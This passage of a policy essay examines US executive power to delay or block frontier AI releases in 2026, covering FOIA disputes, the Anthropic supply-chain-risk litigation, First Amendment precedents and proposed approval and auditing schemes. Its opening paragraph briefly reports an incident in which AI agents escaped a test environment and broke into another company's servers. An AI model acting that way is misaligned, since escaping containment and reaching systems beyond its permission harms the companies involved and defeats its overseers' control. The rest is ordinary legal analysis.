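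Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) draws roughly the same line. The group requests the framework's text, the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access, but says it does not seek the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It points out that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the failure behind the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks of the incident, and outside evaluators published their own analysis the same day. A company describing its own past failure has fewer secrets to protect than an intelligence agency, but it was still possible to publish a good deal about a serious cyberattack.

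In its October letter, the government took the opposite position, saying it could not release any part of the 60 pages it had found. It withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects properly classified material. It withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because they derive from laboratories' confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to hide the names, since a list of organisations using the best hacking model could be commercially sensitive and useful to spies. That reason does not extend to the criteria for choosing partners, which a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the government publish.

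The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework's legal basis. Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the government's authority for the framework. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May and withheld it as privileged. Privilege can properly protect lawyers' advice, but the government could state which law it relies on without releasing the draft. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

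### Discretion that avoids rulemaking and courts

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a June 2026 essay, argues that the order continues a style of governing through broad executive discretion, bypassing ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. If officials ask a company to delay a launch and it agrees, there may be no binding rule open to public comment and no final decision for a court to review, so the company has little to challenge. A customer left off the partner list has even less to challenge. Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." When officials do use a binding power, as with the export-control letter to Anthropic, the export-control statute exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

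Just Security suggests that the largest laboratories may accept this arrangement because they prefer discretion they can influence to a law that binds everyone. It cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which noticed that the order has no criteria for trusted partners and urged companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to position themselves for that status. The advice is sensible because, without criteria to meet, a company does best by getting to know the officials, and large companies are better placed to do that. The essay also warns that, with no time limit on "early" access, the government and a developer could keep a model within a small circle indefinitely.

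Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Just Security concedes that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. A voluntary scheme may have been the only kind available in June, whatever officials preferred. The known restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were also short. But the lack of a statute does not explain why officials would not publish a voluntary framework or give reasons for a binding letter.

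Without those reasons, developers cannot tell what would satisfy the government. In June Axios described the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that created major uncertainty for the industry. The framework may not have reduced that uncertainty much. Its review involves various officials instead of a single office, according to the people who described it to Axios, so a company might satisfy one official but not another who has a different idea of a national security risk.

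Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security decision from a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the June halt had less to do with the model than with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its technology. Published reasons might have confirmed or dispelled that suspicion. In a separate part of the feud, a federal district judge ruled in August that the government's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Officials had invoked security in the Pentagon case too, but they did not persuade a judge who could examine their actions. The ruling does not show that the June directive was also baseless, because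 a different department issued it under a different law.

### How other security regimes publish their procedure

American agencies have long run security programmes with public rules and secret evidence. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is probably the closest to AI testing. Agencies use it to decide whether to tell a software company about a flaw they have discovered or keep it for intelligence work. The White House published the charter in 2017, so anyone can read which agencies take part, what they weigh and how they settle disagreements, but the flaws under discussion stay secret.

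The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It routinely handles intelligence, yet its regulations and timetable are public. A review takes up to 45 days, an investigation normally up to 45 more, and the president then has 15 days to decide. Companies can plan a purchase around those deadlines without seeing any of the intelligence.

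Courts have pushed security agencies in the same direction. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations were normally entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond if they had property or a presence in the United States. The government could keep the classified evidence from the groups and show it to the judges in private. The court applied the same approach to a company in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014).

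### *Ralls v. CFIUS*

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace where the Navy trained. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee told Ralls to stop construction and keep off the sites, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the companies and remove its equipment. He cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might take action that threatened national security.

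Ralls filed papers with the committee, gave a presentation and answered questions, but nobody told it what the evidence was or what about the wind farms worried the government. It had to guess whether the objection was to the turbines' location, which Ralls might have offered to change, or to the owners, in which case evidence about the sites was irrelevant.

The government first argued that the courts had no role because the statute provided that the president's actions "shall not be subject to judicial review". The D.C. Circuit read this as protecting the president's judgement about the security risk, but did not think Congress had clearly barred a claim that the procedure was unfair. The government also argued that Ralls had accepted the risk of losing the companies by buying them without first asking for clearance. The court disagreed because Ralls already owned them under state law,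 and the Constitution does not allow the government to take property without due process.

The judges then weighed Ralls's interest in its property, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest in security. They accepted that the security interest was substantial, but did not think sharing unclassified evidence would harm it. The Constitution therefore required the government to tell Ralls of the official action, give it the unclassified evidence behind that action and let it respond, all before the president issued his order.

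All the classified evidence stayed secret, and the court did not require even a summary of it. Nor did the court decide whether the wind farms were a threat. It left the president's order in place and sent the case back so that Ralls could reply. It also left the government free to argue that executive privilege covered some of the unclassified material. The parties settled in 2015, so no court ruled on whether Ralls's reply should have changed the outcome.

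If the same procedure had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic any unclassified evidence behind its letter, which might well have included Amazon's report. The department could have kept any intelligence about a foreign group classified. Anthropic could then have replied, before its models went offline, that less capable models found the same flaws. If officials had feared an attack within hours, they could have halted the models first and heard the company's response in the following days.

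*Ralls* would not necessarily have required the department to do this, because it protects a company only when the government takes away property or another protected interest. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so the government could argue that an export restriction takes nothing that the Constitution protects. That argument is weaker when the restriction also makes a product unavailable domestically, as it did in June. A company that agrees to a government request, as OpenAI did, would find it harder still to show that officials took anything. The right to see unclassified evidence also helps very little if all the evidence is classified. To guarantee developers a useful reply, Congress would have to require at least an unclassified summary of the government's concern, for requests as well as orders.

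## The case for limiting the government's power to block releases

A right to see the evidence helps a company much more when its regulator has made an honest mistake than when the regulator wants something from the company or wants to hurt it. Free-market critics of the 2026 interventions expect a regulator to have such motives sooner or later, so they regard the power to block a release as dangerous in itself.

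### The argument from leverage

Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that if government approval is the only barrier between a laboratory and its revenue, officials can demand concessions in return. The first demands may be sensible, such as evidence that a model won't help users build cyberweapons, but a later administration could ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

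The longer a company would have to wait for a court ruling, the more officials can extract from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would earn $10 million a day and a lawsuit over a refusal would take 200 days. Even if the company were certain to win, suing would cost it $2 billion in lost earnings, so it would do better to accept any demand that cost less. Waiting would cost even more if a rival had already given in and launched.

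Officials could also use the power to favour particular companies. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the June order for rejecting formal licensing but objects to the government's role in selecting "trusted partners". Crews adds that the government is not a neutral arbiter, because it also funds AI, buys it and uses it militarily. An assessment published by the Hoover Institution was similarly mixed. It preferred the signed order to the draft Trump withdrew but found "a dangerous confusion" in the thinking behind both.

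The events of June lend only modest support to the fear that the government will demand unrelated concessions, since the promises Anthropic is known to have made before it got Fable 5 back all concerned security and testing. Loesel's main example is China, where a registry of algorithms grew into a licensing regime that also checks whether models conform to official ideology. An American company can take its government to court, so China is a poor guide to what would happen in the United States unless American courts fail to protect companies that officials want to punish.

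### Why an informal scheme may be worse than a formal one

The Cato Institute has long opposed an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato commentary by Londoño (2026), concludes that the present arrangement may be worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers defined by Congress. A similar regime for AI would have to publish its reasons and give companies and scientists a chance to criticise and appeal. Londoño finds little or none of this in the White House's process.

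Londoño also accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, so formal procedure evidently doesn't prevent abuse. But it does leave a record, which makes abuse easier to detect and challenge. Under an informal scheme, officials only need to find an existing legal tool to threaten a company with, and Londoño says they have already found two in export controls and supply chain designations. A second commentary, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), warns that this loosely limited power to sanction AI companies endangers constitutionally protected expression.

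If officials rarely intervened, the informal scheme could burden the industry less in total than a licensing statute. A statute would burden every model it covered, year after year, whereas the known interventions in June delayed or interrupted a few products for less than three weeks each. But a developer planning a launch can't know whether officials will intervene, and it has less recourse if they do than it would under a statute. Londoño wants Congress to replace the scheme with a statute that covers only significant risks and sets clear limits on the regulator.

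### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best available test of the retaliation claim is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Although that dispute was about government purchasing rather than model releases, two courts have examined the government's reasons for its actions, which no court has done for the June directive.

Most of the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, are undisputed. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those as well. If it refused,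 he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the department's formal notice on 4 March.

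Hegseth relied on two statutes with different procedures. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems without warning it first, but he must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The statute limits court review when the government restricts disclosure of its decision, although Lawfare identified several ways around that limit.

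The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives suppliers more protection. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but it can act first in urgent national security cases. A company excluded under this Act can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice, as Lawfare explained when Anthropic did so. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

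#### The California ruling

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. According to her ruling, the government's whole rationale rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the department has deployed it, and the department tests each new version before use. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed this.

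According to the memorandum, Michael thought the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this, along with the language of the two social media posts, as direct evidence that Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the government's action. Under First Amendment law, the government then had to show that it would have done the same thing without the criticism. It pointed out that it had acted only after Anthropic refused its terms, and that it had kept negotiating afterwards. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought the continued negotiations weakened the government's case, because officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic were unlikely to have been close to signing a contract with it.

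Lin's ruling also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the designation. She reasoned, citing *Ralls*, that the company could have readily corrected the department's misunderstanding of its technology. Secrecy did not justify skipping these steps, since the government had filed its entire record on the court's public docket. Section 3252's safeguards had also failed, as Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss any less intrusive measure. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

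In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, agrees that national security must not end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's position. A company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but Thayer thinks a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system leaves commanders uncertain whether it will work when they need it. This is a good argument for buying a different model, but not for making a contractor stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

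#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In the second case, a panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the government in April, refusing to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement during an active conflict. But NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes their acknowledgment that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". One was what kind of urgency justifies a shortened procedure.

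At oral argument in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas asked whether, setting aside the rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, the department could still worry about an unpredictable model. All AI models of this kind are unpredictable, so unpredictability can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

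In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The court found no breach of the 2018 Act or the Constitution. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech.

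The two rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks. The 2018 Act uses the milder word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority read this word to cover Anthropic's conduct whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the Act for deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk by openly enforcing contract limits that the department finds unreasonable.

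Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work under the 2018 Act, even though Lin ruled the parallel designation and the wider ban unlawful.

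#### What the dispute says about leverage

The facts support the retaliation claim fairly well. Senior officials threatened a company over a contract, announced a sweeping punishment before anyone had written the risk assessment, and justified it partly by the company's statements to the press. The appeals court's ruling should worry developers even if they accept that the motive was not retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Under the majority's reading, officials might be able to impose that punishment lawfully.

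But Anthropic kept both restrictions, even though it estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It did so surely in large part because Lin suspended the measures 17 days after the company sued. It might have signed if it had been smaller or had expected to wait a year. Fast access to a court therefore limits what officials can extract from a company, even when the courts later disagree about the law.

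### Is a model speech?

Anthropic's retaliation claim concerned what the company said. A broader constitutional argument treats the model itself, or what it produces, as speech. If that is right, blocking a release is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge whether officials were right to stop it.

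Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. In a classic prior restraint, the government forbids publication and must show that the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They think a law classifying AI research as secret would fall into this category. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission before publishing, and courts allow it if the scheme has adequate procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher would put restrictions on publishing a model's weights or offering online access to it in this second category, and they expect courts to uphold a carefully designed scheme.

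#### *Bernstein*

The closest precedent concerns Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student. Export rules at the time required him to get a licence before publishing its source code, the version that programmers write and read. He argued that the requirement prevented him from teaching and discussing his own research. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code was speech.

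By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of encryption software. In 1999 a panel of that court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but there was no deadline if they referred an application to the president. Applicants who were refused a license could not go to court. The rules were an earlier version of the Export Administration Regulations, which the department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

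*Bernstein* is weaker authority than this suggests. The full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so there was never a final ruling. The panel had also stressed that much software is not expressive. It protected source code because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, and offered no opinion on object code, the version that only a machine can readily use.

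#### Code, weights and outputs

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms as speech, but not weights. People write algorithms in ordinary programming languages, study them and argue about them. Weights resemble object code because their purpose is to instruct a machine, and nobody discusses a trillion of them one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans express an architect's ideas but still have to include working fire exits. They admit that the comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike a building, is meant to produce expression.

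Mark and Scher doubt that courts will treat a model as a speaker in its own right, but they think its outputs are probably protected as the speech of the person using it. Someone who writes a pamphlet with Claude is still publishing a pamphlet. Readers have rights too. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda, even though the foreign senders might have had no right to send it.

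If the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, it's harder to treat the weights as mere machinery. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech. An order halting a widely used model stops much lawful writing and research along with the dangerous requests. Even a court that thought the weights themselves had no protection could reasonably ask the government to justify that loss.

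### What *Freedman* would require of a model review

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a Baltimore cinema owner who was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the procedure gave censors too much power to suppress lawful films through delay. The Court required three safeguards. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it, and any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo. The court must then decide promptly.

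A model review that followed *Freedman* might give the government 30 days to test a new model. On day 30 officials would have to clear it or ask a judge to block it, and the judge would have 15 days to rule. If officials did neither, the developer could release the model. The company in the earlier example, which loses $10 million for each day of delay, would lose $150 million by fighting a refusal instead of $2 billion. Officials could still extract a concession worth less than $150 million, but they would have to justify the refusal to a judge within two weeks, which would make an improper demand much riskier.

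The government's 2026 procedures fall well short of this. Officials did not have to defend the open-ended June directive in court, and Executive Order 14409 has no rule for what happens after day 30. The argument that a voluntary review restrains nobody gives the government only a limited defence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which a Rhode Island commission merely "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable, and the distributors understood the advice as a threat.

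A law that puts the burden of proof on the government should specify what officials must prove. If they had to prove that a catastrophe was likely, they would lose almost every case in which a small risk of one justified blocking the release. Congress could instead make them prove a fact that tests can establish, for instance that ordinary users can get the model to build working attacks on current software despite its safeguards.

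*Freedman* is still an imperfect fit, because a censor can watch a film in two hours, while experts may remain unsure what a model can do after a month of testing. Courts also might not require all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for a permit system that disregarded the content of speech, though it still expected adequate standards and access to a court. A review limited to a model's hacking ability would be more like that permit system. If officials also examined the model's political answers, they would be acting much more like Maryland's censors, and *Freedman* should apply in full.

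### The reply: a hazardous product and its victims

Defenders of a blocking power reply that releasing a dangerous model is conduct. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers does so whatever ideas its code expresses. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The same reasoning would probably allow a court to stop a program that attacked power stations.

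This reply is strong when the government's concern is a function, such as building exploits, but weakens as the concern moves towards information. A model that explains how a disease spreads is doing what a textbook does, even though some readers might misuse the explanation. The same model also performs many harmless functions, so an order to disable one dangerous capability is easier to defend than an order to withdraw the whole product.

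Giving the government no power to block releases would also expose people who never agreed to the risk. A hospital attacked with a new model could sue the developer, but the damage might exceed what the developer could pay, and proving which model the attackers used could be very difficult. The developer collects the revenue from releasing early but bears only part of the risk, so its judgement of when to release is not neutral either. Competition makes this worse, since a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one.

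Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, with laboratories sharing significantly more capable models a few weeks before release. That could work well for companies that want to cooperate, and it gives officials little to trade for favours. But it can't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad test result. Londoño's proposal for a statute confined to significant risks comes closer to solving this problem and is compatible with a narrow power to block releases.

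The leverage argument is therefore a much better case for limiting the power than for denying it to the government altogether. Congress could confine the power to a few specified hazards, forbid officials to consider a company's politics or its contracts with other departments, and send every decision to block a release quickly to a judge. Even these limits would not protect a company from an official who used a different law. The Pentagon did not need a power over releases to punish Anthropic, and a new release statute would leave supply chain designations and export controls in place unless Congress restricted those too.

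## The case for approval before release, of the model or of its developer

Supporters of approval before release accept that officials may misuse a power to block, but they worry more about harm that occurs before anyone outside the company has checked the model. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate a technology after a catastrophe. The United States, for example, set up the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher think this approach may fail with AI because people might not recover from a first disaster with a system more capable than they are.

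People who share this worry disagree about what the government should approve. Some want it to approve each model, and only after the developer shows that the model is safe. Others want auditors to check the developer's precautions against published standards, so that no model has to wait for a permit.

### Consent for each model

Mark and Scher describe approval regulation as sound policy but do not say it should come first. They apply it before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights and before it offers access online. They cite an earlier work, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), on how aircraft certification could be applied to frontier AI. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from the laboratory through clinical trials to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory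 Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

Under a procedure based on these recommendations, a developer would apply before training by submitting a safety case, a structured argument that the planned model will be safe enough to release. There would be no model to test yet, so the application could only describe the plan, the security of the weights and the results from earlier models. After training, the developer would add test results and an analysis of who might misuse the model and how.

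The agency would then compare this evidence with its criteria. A court could set the decision aside as arbitrary unless the agency had evidence for the criteria, applied them consistently and had a reasonable basis for failing a model. If the agency approved the model, it could attach conditions. Mark and Scher suggest measures modeled on nuclear accident prevention, such as keeping a system off outside networks and stopping anyone from copying out the weights. Monitoring would continue after release, and a developer that was refused approval could go to court.

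### Why ordinary procedure may be too slow

Mark and Scher's main practical worry is that administrative procedure can't keep up with AI. The delay they describe arises mostly when an agency writes or changes its criteria. Because an approval is an order, the agency would not have to hold a comment period for each model. But it could hardly judge a new kind of model by last year's tests, and a full rulemaking to update them would take most of a year.

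The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another delay. An agency that puts identical questions to ten or more people must first get clearance from the White House budget office, which involves two public notices and several internal reviews. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, and they expect the agency to repeat it whenever it updates its safety requirements. The steps they list add up to 268 days, because their total omits the budget office's own 60-day review. The agency would need clearance even if there were fewer than ten frontier developers, since the implementing regulations treat a reporting requirement in any general rule as reaching ten people.

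They want Congress to exempt the agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act, budget-office review, and notice and comment. Without an exemption, the agency could try the good-cause exception. The D.C. Circuit accepted it in 2004 for aviation security rules adopted in 2003, well over a year after the September 11 attacks. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But relying on good cause is risky. A district court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the government had invoked the exception improperly.

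Tests of frontier models are new, and a complete exemption would remove a chance for outside researchers to point out that one of them measures the wrong thing. Congress could instead let the agency issue interim criteria without proving good cause each time, and take comments while the criteria are in force.

Congress would have to pass a law in any case. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to approve or refuse frontier models in general, and that courts would require a clear statute before letting an agency claim that power.

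### What a developer is owed before approval

An approval scheme also changes what a developer can demand from the government. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university let a teacher's one-year contract end without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court found no violation of due process because the contract gave him no claim to a second year. A person needs more than a hope of receiving something; they need "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it.

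Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find such an entitlement before a model exists. They still expect lawsuits from developers that have spent heavily on preparation, so they want the statute to state when the entitlement begins. A developer whose model passed the published tests would have a fairly good claim if the statute says the agency "shall" approve any model that passes, but a very weak one if it says "may".

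A developer is better protected once it has a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give the driver a hearing on whether he might be at fault. By analogy, an AI agency might have to give a developer a hearing before withdrawing an approval. The Court recognised an exception for imminent danger as early as 1908, in a case about the seizure of spoiled food, and Mark and Scher expect that exception to cover a dangerous model.

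A developer could also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave it a 33-foot strip of access, though it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her claim proceed without requiring her to belong to a protected group. Mark and Scher doubt that many AI developers would win such a claim, but an agency still has good reason to record why it refused one company's model and approved another's.

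### Auditing the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball, who had contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy, returned to the idea in June 2026 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He was about to join OpenAI, which such a scheme would regulate, though he wrote that the essay did not speak for the company.

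Several of the reasons for regulating the developer rather than individual models are technical. A laboratory makes many models, and thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon go out of date. Future models might also keep learning while people use them, with weights that change daily and differ between users, so an agency could not sensibly approve them only once. Some of the risk also comes from internal use, especially if a laboratory uses its best model to build the next one without a release that would trigger a review.

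Ball would start from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish under California and New York law. Auditors would check whether each company follows its own framework and how it governs its internal use of AI. Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay technical experts more than the government does and buy computing power faster, and because foreign governments may trust them more than an American agency. Officials would license the auditors, as they license accountants. Certification could be compulsory, or Congress could encourage it by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits or by having the government buy only from them.

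The obvious objection is that companies would write the standards that auditors judge them by. Ball concedes this but replies that nobody yet knows how to write excellent standards, that the laboratories are best placed to try, and that they will improve their frameworks only with experience of real users. The auditors could develop common standards later. This is a fair answer for the first few years, but during that time a company with a weak framework could pass every audit unless someone could reject the framework itself.

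Ball also predicted that, without a safety standard, the government would refuse every request for a general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the essay appeared, although no standard had been published. The lack of criteria was a problem for developers planning launches, but it did not keep GPT-5.6 off the market for long.

### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes further than Ball's starting point. It would have auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), judge whether the developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire an IVO. Over the previous 36 months, such a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

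An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules and license the IVOs. An applicant would submit its tests and methods, its plan for keeping them current, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. An IVO would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

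The IVO would get access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. If it delivered a report on 1 March, the developer would have 14 days, until 15 March, to describe the corrective steps it had taken or planned. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the government the opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

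A faster procedure would apply when new information overturns an earlier finding, such as when a model shows an unexpected capability. The IVO would have seven days to report, the developer seven more to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. If the IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order under section 8.

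Section 5 requires the developer to say what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, but does not itself require it to adopt them. A developer with inadequate precautions could reply on time that it would change nothing, receive an unfavourable opinion, publish it and keep selling the model. The Under Secretary might prevent this through the licensing rules, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise the developer would face bad publicity, and perhaps trouble with customers and insurers, until a catastrophe was imminent.

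The fines might not worry a large company much either. A developer that denied access or missed a deadline would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. A company with just over $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so even the smallest covered developer could afford a single violation for some time.

The developer would also choose its own IVO, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing the licence. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Auditors might refuse the work without some protection, but this protection leaves the Under Secretary as almost the only person who can punish a careless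 auditor.

### Proof, silence, frequency and appeal

Under model approval, the developer has to show that its model is safe, so inconclusive evidence counts against the developer. If the First Amendment also requires the government to justify a refusal, the developer still has to supply a safety case, and the agency has to show a court what is wrong with it. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act lets a release go ahead while the evidence is inconclusive, and officials can stop it only if they find an imminent catastrophic risk.

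It is also hard to prove whether a model meets the bill's standard for auditors, which is that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offered $20 billion in benefits and might cause $5 trillion in damage. Two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether the chance of disaster was 0.1% or 1%. The model would pass at 0.1%, because the expected damage would be $5 billion, but fail at 1%, where it would be $50 billion.

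An approval statute has to specify whether an agency's silence at the deadline means consent or refusal. Suppose testing is unfinished on the last day, the model would earn $10 million a day, and a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm. If the agency needs 20 more days, waiting costs $200 million when the model is safe, so it is better to wait if the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If the agency needs 200 days, waiting costs $2 billion and the threshold rises to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and revenue is a rough measure of what the public loses, but the example supports allowing one short extension with written reasons and then making the agency decide or go to court.

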